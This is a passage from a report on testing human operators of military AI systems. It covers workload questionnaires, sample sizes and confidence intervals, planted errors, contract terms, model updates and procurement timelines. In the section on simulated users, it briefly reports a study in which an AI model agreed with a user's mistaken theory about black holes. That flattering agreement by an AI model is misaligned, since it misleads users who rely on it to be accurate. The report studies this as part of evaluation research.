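| Performance (0 is perfect) | 20 | 2 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |

The simple average is 53. To get the weighted score, testers multiply each rating by the number of times the analyst picked that aspect, add up the results and divide by 15, which gives 71. The difference comes mostly from physical demand, which lowers the simple average even though it hardly matters for someone sitting at a screen. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) recommends the full procedure because the two averages can differ greatly in particular cases. Other researchers have suggested that even a single rating would give a good estimate. A buyer can compare two suppliers' scores only if both suppliers used the same method.

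The performance scale is also a problem because a high rating means the person did badly. Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, found that this reversal confuses people and leads to wrong answers. If the analyst in the example misreads the scale and gives 80 instead of 20, the weighted score rises from 71 to 79. A supplier could mistake that for a real increase in workload and change a display that works well.

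The evidence for NASA-TLX is weaker than its popularity suggests. According to MeasuringU, a company that studies user experience, the original work included 247 participants and 3,461 data points. But HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a checklist from George Mason University, lists a test of validity in the original publication and none of reliability, meaning whether the scale gives consistent results. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the scale's use in research on human-computer interaction and included a new experiment. It found severe drawbacks in both the scale and how researchers apply it, and disagreement about what mental workload is.

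Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, studied whether the scale could use fewer than its original six aspects of workload for pilots training in a simulator, where some may be less relevant.

Despite these weaknesses, NASA-TLX can be useful for comparing the same analysts with and without the software, or at two rates of work. It is much less useful for setting an absolute limit, since a score of 71 does not show how close the analyst is to missing vehicles. To find that limit, testers have to raise the number of vehicles until performance drops. They can also time the analyst's replies to routine radio messages, which may slow before the analyst starts making mistakes.

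### Why testers combine surveys, behaviour and interviews

Operators' behaviour shows what they did but often not why. Porter and Fealing point out that someone may rely on a machine because they are bored or because the task is too strenuous to do alone. A questionnaire can narrow down the possible reasons, and an interview can uncover ones that the questionnaire's designers did not anticipate.

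Interviews have their own weaknesses. People forget details, may not know why they acted as they did, and may hesitate to criticise a product in front of a senior officer. Recordings help because the interviewer can replay a decision and ask about it.

Mezzacappa and colleagues combined all of these methods. Soldiers filled in questionnaires and took part in group discussions. Researchers spent a month with some units, from before training on new equipment until after the mock battles, and recorded soldiers with body cameras and microphones. The researchers then built the difficulties and errors from earlier exercises into a simulation, where they could measure performance and reliance under controlled conditions.

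One of the live trials ended when all three drones had broken. Evaluators could use a questionnaire afterwards to measure any fall in trust, and the recordings to check what each soldier had seen go wrong. A soldier who trusts a drone less after watching it break has reacted sensibly, and it would be a mistake to train that soldier to trust it more.

The order of the methods matters because each can influence the next. Testers could record behaviour throughout, use a short questionnaire after each condition and save the interviews for the end, since discussing the software's faults could make analysts more careful in the next trial.

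Testers also have to limit how many questions they ask, because an exhausted analyst may start ticking the same box every time. An analyst who completed TOAST and the six NASA-TLX ratings after each of six conditions would give 90 ratings, plus the pairwise choices if testers use weights. Replacing TOAST with the three-item trust questionnaire would cut the 90 ratings to 54. Testers should begin with the decisions they need to make, and can leave out any question whose answer would not change the display, the training or the workload.

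## Designing tests when few operators are available

A military may struggle to spare 30 analysts for a week of testing, even though a developer can run an AI model on a million images overnight. Helmer and colleagues expected tens of participants at best for most systems, and said nobody had demonstrated a way to overcome this limitation. A trial of that size can expose common problems in how operators use a system. But it gives only a rough estimate of how many of the system's errors they correct, and it can hardly ever prove that a serious failure is rare.

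### What 30 trials can show

Take the gun that shoots down drones, whose operators have to stop it in at least 99% of trials where a friendly aircraft enters the area. Suppose 30 operators do one trial each and all of them stop it in time. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *f*)^30. That chance falls to 5% when:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

If a buyer allows a gun a failure rate of at most 1%, and 30 operators each complete one trial without a failure, the buyer can rule out only failure rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one. If the gun needs a crew of three, the 30 operators make only ten crews, and ten trials without a failure rule out only rates above 26%.

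Correction rates (the share of the machine's errors that operators correct) are also hard to estimate precisely. If 30 analysts each check 20 vehicles with a 95% accurate machine, they see 600 outputs but only about 30 errors, or about one each. If they correct 21 of 30 errors (70%), the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from 52% to 83%.

Suppose they also change 12 of the 570 correct outputs to wrong ones. Together, the analysts and the machine get 579 of 600 right, or 96.5%, which is 1.5 points better than the machine alone. The interval for that improvement runs from −0.4 to +3.4 points, so the trial has not established that the analysts help.

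To measure a 70% correction rate to within 5 percentage points either way, testers need about 323 machine errors. A machine that is 95% accurate makes that many in about 6,460 vehicles. At 40 vehicles an hour, reviewing them would take each of the 30 analysts a little over five hours, which is practical for a serious buyer. More accurate machines take longer to test because they give analysts fewer errors to correct. At 99% accuracy, each analyst would need about 27 hours.

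### Why one person's repeated trials count for less

These calculations assume that every result is independent. But an analyst who misses one camouflaged truck will probably miss the next one too, so ten results from one analyst contain less information than one result from each of ten analysts. The design effect measures how much less:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of results from each person, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are. *ρ* is 0 when two results from the same person are no more alike than results from two different people, and 1 when each person's results are all identical. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. The table uses an illustrative *ρ* of 0.2 and a correction rate of 70%.

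| Analysts | Errors seen by each | Total errors | Design effect | Equivalent independent errors | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 | ±16 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 2.8 | 107 | ±9 points |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 10.8 | 139 | ±8 points |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 2.8 | 214 | ±6 points |

Increasing the number of errors per analyst from one to ten helps a lot, but increasing it from ten to 50 makes little difference. However long the trial lasts, 30 analysts can't provide more information than 150 independent results (30 divided by 0.2). A supplier who reports "1,500 operator decisions" without the number of operators omits the more important figure.

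The choice of images can skew results in the same way. If all 30 analysts see the same ten errors and two happen to be obvious, everyone's score goes up. Testers should draw a different set of images for each analyst from a large pool.

Multilevel models are the usual way to analyse such data. They estimate separately how much results vary between analysts, between images and between conditions. They also limit the influence of small samples. For example, if an analyst caught one error out of two, the model's estimate for that analyst moves from 50% towards the group's average. These models require a competent statistician and assumptions about how people differ, and with only 30 people the estimate of *ρ* is rough. They mostly help a buyer see how large the uncertainty is, and do not make it small.

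### Planting errors

Testers can get ten errors per analyst in a short trial by planting them. The best errors to plant are ones the software has made, because invented errors may be easier to spot. Software that is 95% accurate will make about 5,000 errors on 100,000 images, and testers can pick from these at random.

The raw score from such a trial does not predict how the analysts and machine will perform together in real use. Suppose half of the machine's outputs in the trial are wrong, and analysts correct 70% of the errors but spoil 2% of the correct outputs, so 84% of the final answers are right. Putting the same two rates and the machine's real accuracy of 95% into the formula for combined performance gives 96.6%.

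That forecast assumes people behave the same way when errors are rare, which is doubtful. Like the West Point cadets, analysts who see this many errors have good reason to stay alert. If the correction rate fell to 40% in service, the combined result would be 95.1%, barely better than the machine alone.

Testers can check for this by giving some analysts a full shift at the realistic error rate. In eight hours at 40 vehicles an hour, each analyst would see about 16 errors, so 15 analysts would see 240. After adjusting for the design effect, these count as 60 independent errors and give a margin of error of about 12 points. That is enough to detect a drop in the share of errors caught from 70% to 40%, but not from 70% to 65%. A full shift costs far more than a half-hour session with planted errors, but without it the buyer has to guess how often analysts will catch errors in service, which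 is the result that matters most.

### Comparing people with themselves

Differences in skill between analysts can hide the effect of the software. Testing the same people with and without it removes most of the problem. Suppose analysts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a person's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement, testers would need about 125 analysts split into two groups, but about 20 if each analyst works both with and without the software.

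Testing each analyst both with and without the software reduces the number of analysts needed but complicates the test. Half of the analysts should start with the software and half without it, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. Testers also need two sets of equally difficult footage, because analysts remember clips they have already searched. Balancing the order doesn't remove every effect. An analyst who has learned from the software where vehicles tend to hide will use that knowledge in the unaided session, which makes the software look less useful than it is.

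### Choosing the conditions

The possible combinations of weather, terrain, threats and teammates could easily number in the billions or trillions, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Operators can be tested in only a handful of them, so testers should spend most of the operators' time on those where mistakes are likely or would be serious.

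In the earlier example, the software was 98% accurate by day and 82% at night. A trial with 600 vehicles would produce about 12 errors in daylight and 108 in the dark. Testing at night therefore gives nine times as many real errors, without the testers planting any. The buyer still needs some daytime trials, and has to weight the two results by how often units will fly by day and at night.

Engineers can look for risky situations before recruiting operators. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) diagram each point where information passes between person and machine, then go through a list of ways the exchange could fail. Their example is a hypothetical assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Its recommendation might keep changing or take too long to understand. After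 a few such episodes, a controller might ignore the assistant or follow it without understanding it. They trace these problems to small changes in the input and to data near the edge of the design limits, so those are the conditions to test with real controllers. The analysis involves no human trial, so it can't show how often these problems would occur.

Designed experiments let testers learn more from the operators' limited time. Six factors with two settings each, such as day or night and a good or bad radio link, make 64 combinations. A standard design tests only 16 of them and still estimates the average effect of each factor, but it cannot fully separate the interactions between particular pairs of factors. Those interactions may matter when operators are involved. In Singh and Szajnfarber's minefield simulation, enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines greatly changed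 how some divisions of labour performed relative to others. Testers should choose a design that can estimate any interaction that concerns them.

### Stopping early and borrowing earlier results

The Department of Defense's guidebook also recommends sequential testing, where each round builds on the last, and Bayesian statistics, which combine new data with earlier knowledge. Its section on these techniques gives no sample sizes for operators.

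Sequential testing rejects bad products quickly. If the plan for the gun allows one failure in 473 trials, testers can stop at the second failure, which takes 20 trials on average when the true failure rate is 10%. A good gun still needs hundreds of trials to pass.

Testers have to set the stopping rule before the trial begins. Suppose they check the results after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as a difference is significant on an ordinary 5% test. If there is no real difference, they will still find one about 14% of the time. Standard methods correct for repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one.

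Bayesian methods can reduce the number of new trials needed by drawing on earlier ones, but only to the extent that the earlier trials are relevant. For example, if an earlier trial contained 40 errors and the buyer gives it half weight, those errors count as 20. Adding them to 30 new errors narrows the margin of error from 16 percentage points to about 13. If the earlier trial used an older model or unusually keen analysts, the narrower margin is misleading. Buyer and supplier should agree on the weight before either sees the new results.

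### Typical crews on a bad day

Suppliers and commanders like to send their best people to a trial. Testers call these groups golden crews. Suppose 30 analysts have an average correction rate of 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best five would average nearly 85%. A trial with only those five would overstate the typical correction rate by nearly 15 points, more than most software upgrades could add, and no statistical method could detect this from the results alone.

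The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) says an operational test is meant to involve "representative personnel". This is difficult in civil aviation too, because a test pilot may be very good at explaining what is wrong with a display but a poor guide to how an ordinary pilot will react to it. GAMA, a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, calls including representative end users a core best practice in its *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025). The paper follows GAMA's review of reports on the Boeing 737 MAX, which included a request for industry to define the roles of different types of pilots.

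The simplest way to get a representative sample is to draw names at random from the rosters of the units that will use the product. Testers should then report results for novices and experienced users separately. If novices correct 55% of errors and experienced analysts correct 85%, an evenly split group averages 70%, which describes neither. Separate results have wider margins of error because each group is smaller, but a commander whose night shift is mostly novices needs to know the novice rate.

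Test conditions, including unpleasant ones, should be typical too. Testers can schedule sessions at the end of a real shift if they vary which task comes last, so they don't mistake tiredness for a fault in one display. They should also degrade communications. The Department of Defense advises simulating network failures and slow responses to see whether software recovers. With an analyst present, the same test can show whether the analyst notices that the picture is 30 seconds old. The department also warns that methods for testing human-machine teams rely on people responding predictably, which they may not do under stress.

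### Testing before the design is fixed

A small sample matters much less early in development, when the aim is to find faults. If a button confuses 30% of users, a test with five analysts has an 83% chance of exposing the problem, but the chance falls to 23% if it confuses only 5%. Testing five people in the first month, five more after the redesign and another five after that will probably improve the product more than testing 15 at the end.

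Testers can start before the software exists by showing analysts sketches of the screen or having a hidden person play the part of the AI. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends embedding operators with developers early because design changes cost more later. The Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.89, *Test and Evaluation* (2020), already required developmental tests in which actual operators perform complete scenarios, though in a paragraph on business systems. Operators who helped shape the design should not take part in the acceptance trial.

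### Simulators with people in them

Simulations can be virtual or constructive. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, like a pilot in a flight simulator. In a constructive simulation, the people are simulated as well.

Virtual simulation lets testers run more trials with the operators they have. They can show a crew a friendly aircraft with failed identification equipment ten times in a morning, without endangering anyone if the crew gets it wrong. The lack of danger is also the main weakness, since people may take more risks or concentrate less when they know the threat isn't real. The Department of Defense suggests starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as a system matures. It regards simulation as a complement to live tests and warns against using it to replace them. CNAS wants the department to give testers and contractors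 common, validated simulation tools so that each programme does not build its own.

Constructive simulation is attractive when few operators are available, because simulated operators can do a million trials. At the 2024 Seoul session, Helmer and colleagues called effective modelling "highly desirable" but not achievable "in any validated manner". A year later, the Pentagon recommended established programs for modelling operators' workload in its guidebook, but acknowledged that its models and measures of human-machine teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

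### Language models as stand-ins for operators

Since Seoul, researchers have increasingly used large language models to simulate human operators. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) does this for human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people in safety-critical jobs make mistakes. Each simulated operator is a language model with a written role that specifies its knowledge, responsibilities, rank, and behavior under stress, such as whether it defers to authority. This is a cheap way to explore how a crew might make mistakes. But designers learn little about real crews when a simulated operator defers under pressure because they wrote that behavior into its role.

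*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models playing the same customers. The people carried out 165 customer service tasks, such as booking a flight, with an AI agent. The study's similarity index averages six measures, covering how users talk, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of real people scored 92.7 against each other. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing humans.

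Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found an error in the opposite direction. Huang took real chat logs in which an AI assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and had language models write the user's next message. When the assistant's position was wrong, the main simulator disputed it 49% of the time after a challenge and 58% after an endorsement, compared with 24% and 12% for real users. The model's knowledge made it a poor substitute for a mistaken user. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken theory about black holes. The real user repeated the theory, while the simulated user explained why it was wrong.

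This result was exploratory, and another language model decided which positions were wrong. Disputing a chatbot is also different from correcting a targeting error. But an error of this size could reverse a buyer's conclusion. If operators spoil 2% of the correct outputs of a 90% accurate machine but correct 58% of its wrong ones, they raise overall accuracy to 94.0%. If they correct only 12% of the wrong ones, overall accuracy falls to 89.4%.

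A buyer can't correct for this bias by subtracting a standard amount from simulated results, because its size and direction depend on the model. In Huang's study, one Claude model simulating users disputed the assistant about 5 percentage points less often than real people did, and another 18 points more often. Telling the main simulator to use only knowledge the user had shown made it less likely to correct the user's own mistakes, but hardly changed how often it disputed wrong challenges.

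*Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise found simulated users unreliable when it compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated a simulated experiment with real people and got very different results, partly because people settle for an answer that is good enough, as analysts with 40 vehicles an hour to check will also do.

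These studies weaken the case for the middle tier that Kulveit and colleagues proposed, in which AI models of users come between machine-only tests and trials with people. None of the studies involved military crews, so they do not rule out a validated model of an operator. Testers can still use simulated operators to find software that crashes after an unexpected reply, or to help choose test conditions, but the correction rate used in an acceptance decision should not come from simulations.

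A military that wants to use simulated operators more widely would have to validate them against its own crews. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which researchers show that a model reproduces some known human results and then treat it as interchangeable with people. Some check only that the effects go in the same direction, while others compare the size of the effects or the full distribution of answers. Matching the direction is not enough for a buyer, because a simulator could correctly show that analysts catch fewer errors at night and still be off by 30 percentage points.

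A stricter check would use the simulator to predict a trial's results before it is run. The predictions would cover how much individual analysts will differ and the correction and wrongful override rates for each condition, including conditions the simulator's developers had never seen. Testers would then run the trial and compare its results with the predictions. But a trial of 30 analysts with ten planted errors each measures the real correction rate only to within about 9 percentage points, so a simulator that matches the trial perfectly could still be wrong by about 9 points. Combining trials of several similar products would narrow that margin, if militaries measured the same things in the same way.

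## Putting operator tests into contracts and repeating them in service

A supplier has to pass an operator test only if the contract requires one. The contract also settles who is responsible for particular risks and failures, as Goussac and Boulanin point out in their SIPRI study. But companies design and price their products before signing, so the buyer has to announce the test in the tender.

### From the tender to the trial

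Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect from suppliers of military AI, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test protocols. Companies could then design products to meet these expectations, which costs less than changing them later. For a human-inclusive system, a ministry would also have to describe the typical operator, the longest training course it will accept and how it runs operator trials. A start-up with no army contacts could then recruit similar people to test its product and find the worst faults before it bids. The ministry can publish the method but keep the test footage secret, to stop suppliers from tuning their products to the test.

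For the drone software, the tender might ask each bidder for:

- the software's accuracy, the analysts' correction rate and their wrongful override rate in each important condition
- the number of people in the supplier's own trials, and how the supplier chose them
- the training course, including its length and final test
- the assumptions about users, such as how many marks an analyst can check in an hour
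- the version of the software that produced the results

The buyer then has to check these claims. Goussac and Boulanin want states to keep their own experts for this or use trusted outside evaluators. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that 49 specialists helped to write, advises governments to run additional tests even when an ally has already tested the product. In an operator trial, the buyer should also choose the analysts, hold the footage and score the answers. Otherwise, a supplier could bring a hand-picked crew to an independent laboratory.

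Buyers need enough skill to judge the evidence. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) proposes basic AI training for all of the UK's defence procurement officers, because products bought for other reasons increasingly contain AI. Officers who manage riskier AI purchases would get specialist training in evaluation, assurance, data rights and the life cycle of AI systems. That list doesn't include human factors, so an officer with this training might accept a claim about "1,500 operator decisions" without asking how many operators made them. Adding a human factors specialist to the panel that judges bids would probably be quicker than training every officer.

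### Who answers for a failed trial

The supplier controls the software and the display, and usually writes the training course. The military decides who attends the course, how much time they get for it and how many hours they work. If analysts using the software miss the performance target set for the two combined, the supplier can blame the analysts and the military can blame the product.

Acceptance terms can settle much of this in advance. The contract states the conditions under which the supplier promises the combined result, and testers check on the day whether those conditions hold. They also measure the software alone and the analysts alone. The terms might read:

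| What the trial shows | Who puts it right |
|---|---|
| The software alone misses its accuracy target | Supplier |
| The software meets its target, but typical analysts with the agreed training miss the combined target | Supplier, unless the buyer dictated the display or the division of work |
| Analysts who met the entry conditions fail the course's final test | Supplier, if it wrote the course |
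| Analysts had less training or more work than the contract states | Buyer, who pays for a new trial |
| Analysts working by eye do worse than the contract assumes | Buyer |
| The cause is unclear | An evaluator whom both sides named in the contract decides |

Suppose the contract assumes that analysts find 85% of military vehicles by eye and requires them to find 90% with the software. In the trial, they find only 75% by eye but 88% with the software. Refusing to pay the supplier would be unfair, because the software added 13 percentage points and the contract required only five. But the analysts still miss too many vehicles for the ministry to put the system into service. The contract should separate the decision to pay the supplier from the decision to field the system.

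Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies supply the parts. The US Department of War's AI strategy (2026) tells programme managers to buy systems whose components another company can replace without the main contractor's help. If one company's display then shows marks produced by another company's component, the contracts may not make either company responsible for the combined result. The buyer can pay a lead contractor to take on that responsibility, or accept the risk itself.

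The two sides also have to share the risk of an unlucky trial. A trial in which 24 analysts each see 20 military vehicles produces 480 results. If each analyst's results are as correlated as in the earlier example (*ρ* = 0.2), the 480 results give about as much information as 100 independent ones. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, the analysts would have to find about 95% of the vehicles in the trial. A system with a true rate of 93% meets the requirement but has only about one chance in four of passing. Suppliers might raise their prices to cover that risk, or not bid.

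A larger trial reduces the problem. If the result falls between 90% and 95%, the buyer could also pay part of the price, restrict the product to exercises, and pay the rest once further trials have settled the matter.

Repeated attempts create the opposite risk, that an inadequate product passes by chance. If a product that falls slightly short has a 10% chance of passing any one trial, it has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three. The contract should limit the number of attempts and require a real correction, new analysts and new footage for each repeat trial. If the product still fails, the buyer can end the contract or accept the product at a lower price for use in the conditions in which it passed, such as daylight.

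Standard clauses on operator tests would save each programme from writing its own. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing, remedies and performance monitoring, according to Goussac and Boulanin. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the department issued templates for tenders and contracts to make suppliers document that their language models are truthful and politically neutral. The department could issue similar templates for operator trials.

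### How a better model can produce worse results

*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that buying machine learning is more like buying a service than a finished product, because people have to keep maintaining the model. Each new version may be more accurate, but it can make mistakes in cases where users have learned to trust the model.

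Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with an online game. Paid participants judged whether 150 boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could get the right answer without Marvin, but then earned nothing. Always accepting would earn them nothing on average, so they had to learn where Marvin failed, which might be on every blue square, for example.

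After 75 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the new version made no new kinds of error, participants scored higher than people who kept the old one. When it made new kinds of error, they scored lower. Their scores stabilized again as they learned the new pattern, but they received feedback after every box. An analyst in service may not find out for weeks, if ever, that a mark was wrong, so relearning could take much longer.

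The same effect can appear in the drone example with 2,000 vehicles. The figures are illustrative.

| | Old version, 95% accurate | New version, 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors | 100 | 40 |
| Errors the analysts correct | 70 | 4 |
| Correct marks the analysts spoil | 19 | 20 |
| Final errors | 49 | 56 |
| Combined performance | 97.6% | 97.2% |

The analysts knew the old version did poorly on camouflaged trucks, so they checked those marks carefully. The new version does well on the trucks but confuses farm vehicles with missile launchers, and nobody has told the analysts. They would have to correct at least 12 of the 40 errors to benefit from the update.

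Engineers can check for this problem before any analyst sees the new version. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. The second performed better on every task, but its compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Most updates change a model less than this one did.

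Newer language models have the same problem on a smaller scale. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether documents matched a search query. In one test, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older version's correct judgements. Going back lost 21.8% of the newer version's, so a unit that returns to an old version after a bad update may also need to check it again. The losses also depended on the prompt, so changing the model's instructions can matter too.

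*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal warning sign that a particular answer would go from right to wrong after an update. The buyer therefore has to run both versions on the same cases. This needs no operators, and testers can use the cases that got worse as planted errors in a short trial with analysts. A contract could also set a minimum compatibility score. Bansal and colleagues found that penalising new errors during training can often reduce them without losing much accuracy. A ministry would have less influence over a commercial model that its developer updates for millions of customers.

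Telling operators that the software has changed is probably not enough. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct a software agent in a simple grid game, then choose between its old and new behaviour. All of them knew that an update could make the agent worse, but they were biased towards assuming that their corrections had helped. They were significantly better at judging updates after seeing both versions side by side in a situation where the two differed most. The participants had helped shape the updates, so analysts who only receive one may be more sceptical. Still, a briefing that shows which farm vehicles the new version misidentifies should be more useful than one that reports a three-point gain in accuracy.

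### When to test again

The UK's JSP 936 requires continuing assurance whenever someone modifies a model, but CSIS found that this requirement has not yet become concrete contract terms. The United States has a similar gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) rates the Pentagon's rules for buying software as only partly adequate for systems already in service, because they contain no clear triggers for detecting a decline in performance, retraining the model or reauthorising it.

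CSIS recommends that contracts list the triggers for a retraining decision and name the person who makes it. Its triggers are signs of declining performance, incident reports from operators, significant changes in the operating environment and new defence policy. Suppliers would have to disclose which underlying AI models their product uses and give notice before they materially change a service. CSIS also wants to ringfence money for monitoring and retraining, because contracts too often treat this work as optional.

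These triggers would tell the ministry when to reconsider the model. A human-inclusive system also needs triggers for changes in the people:

| Change | First check |
|---|---|
| New model version, or return to an old one | Compare both versions on stored images, then test analysts on the differences |
| New display or alerts | Have a few analysts use it at a realistic pace |
| New mission, terrain or enemy tactics | Measure the software on new footage, then run a trial in those conditions |
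| Shorter or different training | Test newly trained analysts with planted errors |
| Crew turnover | Recalculate the correction rate for the new mix of experience |
| Fall in performance, or a serious incident | Replay the recorded cases with the software alone, analysts alone and both together |
| No change for a set period, such as a year | Run a short test with planted errors |

Staff turnover can matter as much as a software update. In the earlier example, novices corrected 55% of errors and experienced analysts 85%. If the share of novices rises from half to 80%, the average correction rate falls from 70% to 61%, even with the same software. Experienced users can also misjudge the system when the mission changes. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that people who have seen an AI do well may carry high expectations into a very different task.

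CSIS proposes a faster approval route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same kind of operations. Material changes, such as a new architecture or a new type of mission, would still need fuller assurance. The proposal is sensible because a full trial for each small update would use up analysts' time. But retraining on fresh data can change which cases a model gets wrong, as in the example of the farm vehicles. An update should count as routine only if it leaves the display unchanged and adds few errors in cases where operators have learned to trust the model.

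The officer who decides on retraining may not know that a unit has shortened its course or lost half of its experienced analysts, and the supplier won't know either. Units and training schools would have to report these changes, just as the supplier reports updates.

### What usage logs can measure

A military can learn a good deal from logs without running a trial. Logs can record which version was running, which marks analysts accepted or changed, how long each decision took and when analysts switched the software off. A sudden fall in the time per decision, or a rise in dismissed alerts, is a good reason to investigate.

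The main thing missing from the logs is the correct answer, so a rise in the share of the software's marks that analysts accept is hard to interpret. The logs also omit any vehicle that both the software and the analyst missed. To measure errors, someone has to review a sample of the recorded footage later, preferably with better information than the analyst had.

Monthly reviews can quickly reveal a sharp rise in errors, but they could miss a slow rise for months. If reviewers check 100 accepted marks in a month and find two wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%. If they found the same proportion every month for a year, the range would narrow to about 1.3% to 3%.

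The AutoPractices toolkit suggests a military version of an aircraft's black box that would record events from the viewpoint of the people involved as well as technical data. For the drone analyst, this could include the screen at the moment of the decision, the number of vehicles waiting and any radio orders. Investigators would still have to interview the analyst to learn why a wrong mark seemed right. Analysts who expect commanders to use the logs for discipline may learn to wait a few seconds before accepting a mark so that they appear to have checked it.

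The Department of War ordered measures of how much AI is used and how it affects missions, and said it would base future funding mainly on them. A usage measure alone could reward a product that makes operators perform worse. In the earlier comparison of day and night, for example, group A used the software for 93% of night batches and would have done better without it.

### Whether there is time for operator trials

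The UK Ministry of Defence started sorting its purchases into three groups on 1 April 2026. According to UK Defence Journal, it aims to cut the time for major platforms from six years to two and for upgrades from three years to one. The third group, which Army Technology says includes software, AI and off-the-shelf drones, has a target of three months. CSIS reports that the ministry previously took an average of 6.5 years to award a contract above £20 million.

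US leaders are pushing even harder. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy calls for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". But Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the department also committed to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, its project to give commanders AI agents.

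The case for speed is serious. Goussac and Boulanin write that an advantage from AI in Ukraine can disappear within months as the enemy develops countermeasures. Ukrainian units can order directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. If software helps analysts find launchers that are firing at their own troops, delaying it by six months means more of those troops die. Even perfect test evidence would be of little use if it covered an obsolete version.

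Running a full trial for every update would be too slow. If 24 analysts each spend two days in training and one in the trial, each trial takes 72 working days of their time, or 864 days a year with monthly updates. A half-day monthly test with ten analysts, focused on cases where the versions differ, would take 60 days a year.

Much of the remaining work can run alongside the purchase. As Army Technology describes it, the UK's three-month target is for signing a contract, so it leaves room for a trial afterwards. The UK's procurement model already favours fielding a basic version quickly and improving it, and CSIS wants each round of a fast contract to produce evidence in proportion to the risk. For the drone software, the sequence might be:

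| Stage | Work with operators | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tender | Measure analysts by eye and prepare secret footage | None |
| During the three months | Five analysts try each leading bid | None |
| First three months after signature | Analysts use the software on recorded or duplicate footage, then take the acceptance trial | Exercises only |
| After a pass | Review samples and watch for triggers | Operations within the tested conditions |
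| Each update | Compare versions and run a short operator test | Unchanged, unless the test fails |

The first stage saves the most time because the ministry can reuse the footage and the results obtained by eye for every bidder. The US strategy leaves room for this approach, since it calls for field experiments that put AI in operators' hands and gather feedback within days. Testers could plant known errors in these experiments and count how many the operators catch, since the operators' opinions alone would not be enough.

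Staged testing can still fail if a temporary permission becomes permanent. Once a unit depends on the software, its commander will be reluctant to switch it off just because a trial is late. The permission should expire on a fixed date unless the operators have passed their tests. A senior commander could extend it in an emergency, but should have to sign for the extension and state which tests have not been completed.

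## Where human factors and safety standards fall short for AI

A buyer can draw parts of an operator test from the standards defence ministries already have for fitting equipment to people. Anthony and Boardman (2016), in *Human Factors Integration (HFI)*, reduced the British approach to one question: can these people, with this equipment and training, do their tasks to a set standard under agreed conditions?

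Helmer wanted testers to answer much the same question about AI. The established standards help, but they leave each project to choose most of its own measures, and they suit machines whose behavior doesn't change after testing.

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy, JSP 936, requires projects that develop or buy military AI to follow the human factors process in an older policy, JSP 912. But the ministry acknowledges in footnote 13 of JSP 936 that JSP 912, the related Defence Standard 00-251 and their technical guides "do not specifically address AI technologies".

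The main American documents are MIL-STD-1472 on design, MIL-STD-46855 on the design process, MIL-STD-882 on safety and Instruction 5000.95 on human systems integration.

| Document | Edition | What it governs | What the supplier has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 912 | Directive 2021, guidance 2024 | How UK ministry staff manage human factors | Only what the contract passes on |
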